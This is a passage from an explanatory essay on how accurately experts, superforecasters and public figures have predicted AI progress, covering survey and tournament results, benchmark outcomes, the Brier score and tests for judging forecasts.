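The median was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on METR's day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected this by 2027.

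The two groups still disagreed about what faster progress would do to the world. They considered four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. Experts generally thought acceleration on that scale would mean AGI, while superforecasters were divided about this and expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way.

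There were so few participants that replacing one or two could have changed the medians noticeably, and on some questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. The organisers also chose experts with technical experience in AI or experience of forecasting it, so the group was not typical of AI researchers. The study is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the chance of an explosion.

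### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented record of AI forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved, including four about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

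| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely event does not prove that a forecast was bad, since things with a 9% chance should happen 9% of the time. Four unlikely events together are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000. However, the rapid improvement of language models caused all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four. The experts made the same mistake to a smaller degree.

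Superforecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress. In the same tournament, they expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and far more accurate than members of the public.

Neither group's individual forecasters did better than either of two simple rules, predicting no change or continuing the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

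### From the 2025 survey to the mathematics of 2026

Later forecasts have had much the same problem. Near the end of 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had together solved three. The improvement in ability therefore seems smaller, but the score was still reached five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

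A group of 421 people did better in an online survey about the year ahead, taken at the start of 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the experts' standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
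| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

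Some of the accuracy came from good timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, and o3 had already raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. More surprisingly, revenue was nearly twice what respondents predicted, even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

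*AI 2027* made dozens of specific predictions, which is unusual for a scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the same team, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. *AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers, partly because its starting figure was too high.

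Lifland and colleagues graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Progress was at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace if each type of prediction gets equal weight, while the median individual prediction was at 84%. By the summer of 2026 they had raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. In November, they calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* projected for five months later. The scenario had gone from too fast to too slow on the measure that matters most to its plot, though a single new study changed the result.

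Todd (2026) makes the widest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

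He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he chose figures halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that when ability grows exponentially, a score can double from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%.

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem that hard was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Prize problems, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human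 and AI forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

Todd and most other forecasters did not expect AI to have had large effects on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't. His comparison covers a period of unusually fast AI progress, when anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate. But four years of errors in the same direction, starting with the 2022 tournament, are hard to explain by luck.

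### Musk's dates and other public predictions

Elon Musk has predicted human-level AI several times. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" and smarter than every human on Earth within five years (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He had previously expected full AGI in 2029. In January 2026, after the first of those dates had passed, he gave nearly the same forecast for the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. His predicted date had moved one or two years later in 21 months.

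Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will 'make AGI' after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) calls this a pattern, and notes that every year from 2019 to 2025 Musk said Teslas would drive themselves by the end of the year. Electrek is openly hostile to Musk, but the dates are on record. The 2029 forecast could still come true. If it does, his original date will have been more accurate than the sooner dates that replaced it.

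AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Musk's end-of-2025 date, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are too few to give a success rate, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones.

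Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He found that they were the main group to have been too optimistic, but only slightly, and that what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18. Both assessments can be right, because the website's ratings depend on whether a prediction came true on time, while Todd considers how late it was. Amodei missed the deadline, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code. Hinton's prediction was wrong by much more. A one-year delay matters much more to an investor who was told "next year" than to someone forecasting the 2030s.

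Sceptics have also been wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Todd records that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over

The 2022 tournament did not find that the best benchmark forecasters agreed about an intelligence explosion, though such agreement would have been a good reason to listen to them. Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later.

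Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI forecasts were once decades apart, largely because they disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal. RE-Bench measures research ability, but its tasks are well-defined and give quick feedback. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the 2025 RE-Bench score exactly and still been badly wrong about how close AI was to running a research project.

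An explosion is also a different kind of event because it would break the trend. The simplest rule in the tournament, continuing the trend, was at least as accurate as the forecasters. But someone who always follows that rule will be right every year until an explosion happens, so their record is no evidence that one won't happen.

Alexander raises the same doubt about AI forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably as good as superforecasters on a test of ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the institute had found AI much worse at conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?". Most of the important questions about an intelligence explosion are conditional, such as how much progress would speed up if AI took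 over all the research. Methods that work elsewhere also keep producing forecasts of AI progress that are too low.

There is a little evidence on how accurately forecasters predict AI's effect on the pace of research, as opposed to its scores. Ryan Greenblatt's prediction for 2026 and the AI Futures Project's August model both put that effect well below METR's later estimate. This fits the general record of underestimation, but both forecasts were compared with the same uncertain measurement at one company.

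The AI Futures Project's latest forecast will provide better evidence fairly soon. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the whole team's predictions will have been too early. If AI doesn't match the top experts at nearly everything by then, that would be much weaker evidence, at least against the predictions of team members who gave such AI only a 35% chance.

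## How a claim is told apart from an evidence-based forecast

A forecast has to be clear enough that people can later check whether it was wrong. Musk's prediction at Davos and Clark's prediction about automated research come close to this standard. Musk's and Altman's statements that we are "in the singularity" do not, and neither do Musk's odds that we live in a simulation, even though they include a number.

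### Seven tests

Much of the evidence about good forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament with hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won the tournament with thousands of volunteers. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results. Each year the project named its best 2% of volunteers "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status the following year, so they were not just lucky. The project also gave an hour of training to randomly chosen volunteers, which improved accuracy in all four years.

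In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for similar standards for AI predictions. They defined a prediction as anything that narrows down what we should expect, and tried to restate vague predictions so that evidence could count against them.

This work suggests seven tests. A good forecast includes a defined event, a date, a probability, and a mechanism or trend that supports it. It also has a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The forecaster should have a record that others can score, and should revise the forecast when the evidence changes.

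Defining the predicted event is difficult, even when it seems clear. Armstrong and Sotala thought Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 was clear enough to check as it stood. To pass, a machine has to convince a judge, through typed messages, that it is human. Live Science notes that researchers have claimed for years that AI can do this, but AI Forecast Ledger still listed the prediction as unsettled in September 2026. Whether a machine passes depends on who the judges are and how long they have.

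Words are a poor way to give a probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The analyst Sherman Kent had meant about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test whether exact numbers are more informative than rounded ones. Rounding off the superforecasters' numbers made them less accurate, according to Kokotajlo, so the detail contained information.

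Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on the criterion used to judge it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger lists this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans, and the site's rule was set years after the deadline. The one prediction listed as correct came from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano on whether AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The contest has its own cutoff for gold, which left little room for dispute about the result.

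A forecast also needs a reason for its date. Armstrong and Sotala observe that people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take but bad at predicting new insights. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem. Forecasters' worst recent error was about when AI would solve a problem of that difficulty. A trend in computing power therefore supports a date for human-level AI only if there is good reason to think that no new insight is missing. Many of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied gave no such reason. Clark (2026) gives one in *Automating AI Research*, where he argues at length that most AI research is routine engineering.

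Superforecasters usually make frequent, small changes to their forecasts and occasionally a big one. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions and explained which measurements or judgements had changed. By contrast, in the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk gives a new date for AI smarter than any human without mentioning his previous one, which had passed a few weeks earlier.

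Nobody knows how much these habits help with forecasts for 2050. Most of the tournament's questions were about events less than a year away, and Kokotajlo notes that geopolitics becomes much harder to predict after about two years. The tests are still useful for distant dates because without them nobody could tell who had been right.

### The Brier score

Tetlock's tournament used the Brier score, which measures how far a probability was from what happened:

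Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If you give an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, your score is 0.9², or 0.81, while someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04. If it does happen, you score 0.01 and the other person scores 0.64. Anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

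Because the error is squared, exaggerating your confidence worsens your average score. Suppose you forecast many events that each have a 70% chance of happening. If you answer 70% every time, your score will average 0.21. If you answer 90% to sound more impressive, it will average 0.25, which is no better than answering 50%.

A single score means little. Tetlock and Gardner describe a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health care law. The court upheld it, and a prominent journalist called the forecast wrong, although it had given that outcome a 25% chance. Over many questions, luck matters less. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16, roughly the middle of the tournament, while one who says 93% and is right 93% of the time averages about 0.07, close to the best superforecasters. (Kokotajlo's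 own figures are twice as large because the original version of the score adds up the errors for both outcomes.)

### Six statements compared

The table applies the first five tests. A record and a habit of revision belong to a forecaster, not to a single statement.

| Statement | Defined event | Date | Probability | Reason given | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: "We are in the Singularity" | No | Now | None | AI is already superhuman at many things | None |
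| Altman: "We are now, like, in the singularity" | No | Now | None | Gradual gains in ability, in his 2025 blog post | None |
| Musk at Davos: AI "smarter than any human" | Partly | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might" for 2026, near certainty for 2027 | The pace of AI progress | None, but others could agree on one |
| Clark: AI trains its own successor without people | Mostly | End of 2028 | About 60% | Trends on public tests, and the routine nature of most AI research | None, but the company that did it would know |
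| Expert panel: AGI | Yes | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | About 40% by 2050 | Differs between panellists | Majority vote of the panel |
| Musk: we live in a simulation | Yes, but it is not an event | None | Billions to one | Games are becoming more realistic | None |

A famous person's prediction isn't necessarily one that people can score. Musk made three of the six statements, and his Davos prediction has two dates close enough to check soon, but it still needs a test. One candidate is the list of ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage drew up for a bet. People would have to agree on the test before looking at the result. Otherwise Musk, who already says superintelligence has arrived, and Marcus, who counted few of the ten tasks as done in the summer, could each declare the prediction settled in his own favour. Musk's "might" for 2026 can't be scored, for the same reason as "a serious possibility".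 If "no later than next year" meant 95%, his penalty for a miss at the end of 2027 would be 0.90.

Clark's forecast will score 0.16 if the event happens by the end of 2028 and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone would first have to settle whether an AI counts as working alone if people choose its goals or approve its budget. Clark also expects a model to train its own successor in a small demonstration within a year or two, though the most advanced models may take longer. People can check that prediction earlier. Armstrong and Sotala recommend such interim predictions because experts improve when they get quick feedback, which forecasts of human-level AI usually don't provide.

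The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has the most exact definition of AGI, but its forecast may be the last of the scorable ones to be settled. Settling it also depends on the panel still existing to vote. The panel's short-term questions, such as the longest time horizon by the end of 2026, will provide a track record much sooner.

Musk's simulation odds look more precise than his Davos prediction but are much harder to test. The Conversation quotes his 2016 argument that games are on track to become indistinguishable from reality and that people could play them on billions of computers or set-top boxes, so the odds that we are in base reality are "one in billions". That number comes from counting imaginary devices, and the Brier formula can't score it because there is no outcome to compare it with.

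Armstrong and Sotala tried to find checkable predictions even in philosophical arguments. Musk's argument contains one, which is that people will make games players can't tell from reality. This would be a proper forecast if it had a date and a rule for judging whether it came true. If it did come true, it would support one step of his argument but would not show that anyone had simulated us.

### Expertise and motive

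People often judge a prediction by who made it, but Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive seemed to show that expertise didn't help. Experts and non-experts gave very similar answers, and both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years away. Dates in that range are close enough to sound important, but a forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

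The comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column that Armstrong and Sotala read as marking experts recorded how each person reached the prediction. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The two groups therefore seem to differ, although the data are sparse and optimists may be more likely to work on AGI. The new figures don't show which group is more accurate.

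A more common objection is that company leaders benefit from excitement about AI. Musk, for example, declared the singularity while xAI was closing a funding round. In March 2026 he said that Tesla would make AGI, which Electrek saw as an attempt to attach a carmaker with falling sales to the AI boom. Marcus writes that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. Musk also said at Davos that for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right", which is another reason for caution because a forecaster should try to be right.

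In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna ask whose interests the excitement about AI serves. Bender told KQED that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that people have used the term since 1955 to sell an idea. She and Hanna suggest starting with who benefits from a technology, who is harmed and what those people can do about it, according to Scroll.in. These are good questions for a government deciding what to regulate, but the answers would not show whether AI will be able to train its own successor by 2028.

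*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that nobody can work out whether AI is dangerous by debating executives' schemes. This is right, and it also applies to claims about the speed of AI progress. A person who profits from a claim may exaggerate it, but the claim can still be true.

AI executives did not invent the idea that AI is dangerous. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, by worldspiritsockpuppet, points to a community that had been discussing the danger for decades. The researcher David Krueger made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, though he accepted that executives may sometimes exaggerate. Good's 1965 paper had already made its prediction of a last invention conditional on the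 machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

There is also some evidence that fear is not simply a sales technique. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* examines the theory that executives stir up fear for profit, and its author has argued that leaders tend to talk less about extinction as their companies grow. If fear were mainly good for business, one would expect them to talk about it more. But growing companies might also go quiet to avoid regulation, so this is evidence against the sales motive but doesn't rule out others.

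People's actions can show whether they believe what they say. Axios reported in August that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several top researchers to start a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. It called this and other departures the clearest institutional evidence yet that the people building AI see something extraordinary coming. They probably do, but sincere people can be wrong, and founders also have a reason to make claims that attract investors.

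Motive matters most when a claim depends on trusting the speaker. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett, had made the same prediction. "We are in the Singularity" would persuade almost nobody if an archbishop said it, because little supports it except Musk's authority. Clark's essay would lose much less of its persuasiveness under another name, since he relies mainly on public test results. His job at Anthropic could still have affected which results he chose.

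Critics have interests as well. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and Marcus has a bet and a long public record of scepticism to defend. Obsolete describes the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who has promoted the theory that warnings about AI are hype, as a "conflicted" critic of safety policy. These interests don't show that the critics are wrong, but their predictions should face the same tests. Marcus's reply to Musk and Altman does not do very well on them. He gives a date but no probability. He writes that superintelligence will "most likely" not arrive this decade, then a few lines later makes the much stronger claim that any singularity is not going to happen this decade.

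### Strange forecasts, missed dates and broken trends

Some people reject forecasts because they sound like fiction. Clark writes that automated AI research had for decades seemed like "a science fiction ghost story", but the public data persuaded him it might be a real trend. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario in which chatbots turned into agents, wrote notes to themselves as they worked and talked about their feelings. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical predictions mostly came true. Nardo thinks such forecasters succeeded because they took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. One successful scenario is weak evidence, because people remember the strange predictions that came true and forget many that didn't. But most forecasters have also underestimated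 AI since 2022, which suggests they gave too much weight to how odd fast progress sounded.

Another mistake is to treat a missed date as proof that the mechanism behind it can't work. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his error about the date is little evidence about whether such a machine could design a better one. Clark comes close to this mistake when he says that a miss in 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. If a forecaster sees an 80% chance that current methods can automate AI research at all, and a 75% chance that, if they can, it will happen by the end of 2028, the combined probability is Clark's 60%. If the date then passes without success, the forecaster's confidence in the methods should fall from 80% to 50%. That is a large drop, but it doesn't prove that the methods can't work, because a shortage of chips or a new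 law could also have caused the delay.

Repeated misses should count against a forecast more than a single miss does. If a forecaster responds to every miss by naming a new date and never becomes less confident, no result can count against the proposed mechanism, and the prediction becomes as hard to test as the simulation hypothesis.

People can also keep trusting a trend after its causes have changed. Anyone who relied on the 1960 population curve after richer parents stopped having more children would have made this mistake. Armstrong and Sotala suggest looking for such weak points by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They found that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. Recent AI trends depend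 on more, including rapid growth in spending and electricity.

At Davos, Musk predicted AI smarter than all of humanity by about 2030, but he also said that electricity was the main limit on using AI and that companies might soon make more chips than they could switch on. He proposed putting data centres in space, which he expected to be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. If that takes longer, the electricity limit he identified could slow the growth behind his 2030 date.

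Politics could break the trend too. Nardo notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was much less accurate about politics and culture than about technology. Kokotajlo expected, for example, a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other. Nobody can tell whether the United States and China will race or negotiate by extrapolating a trend. The AI Futures Project therefore makes its forecast for 2027 conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. If someone does, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.
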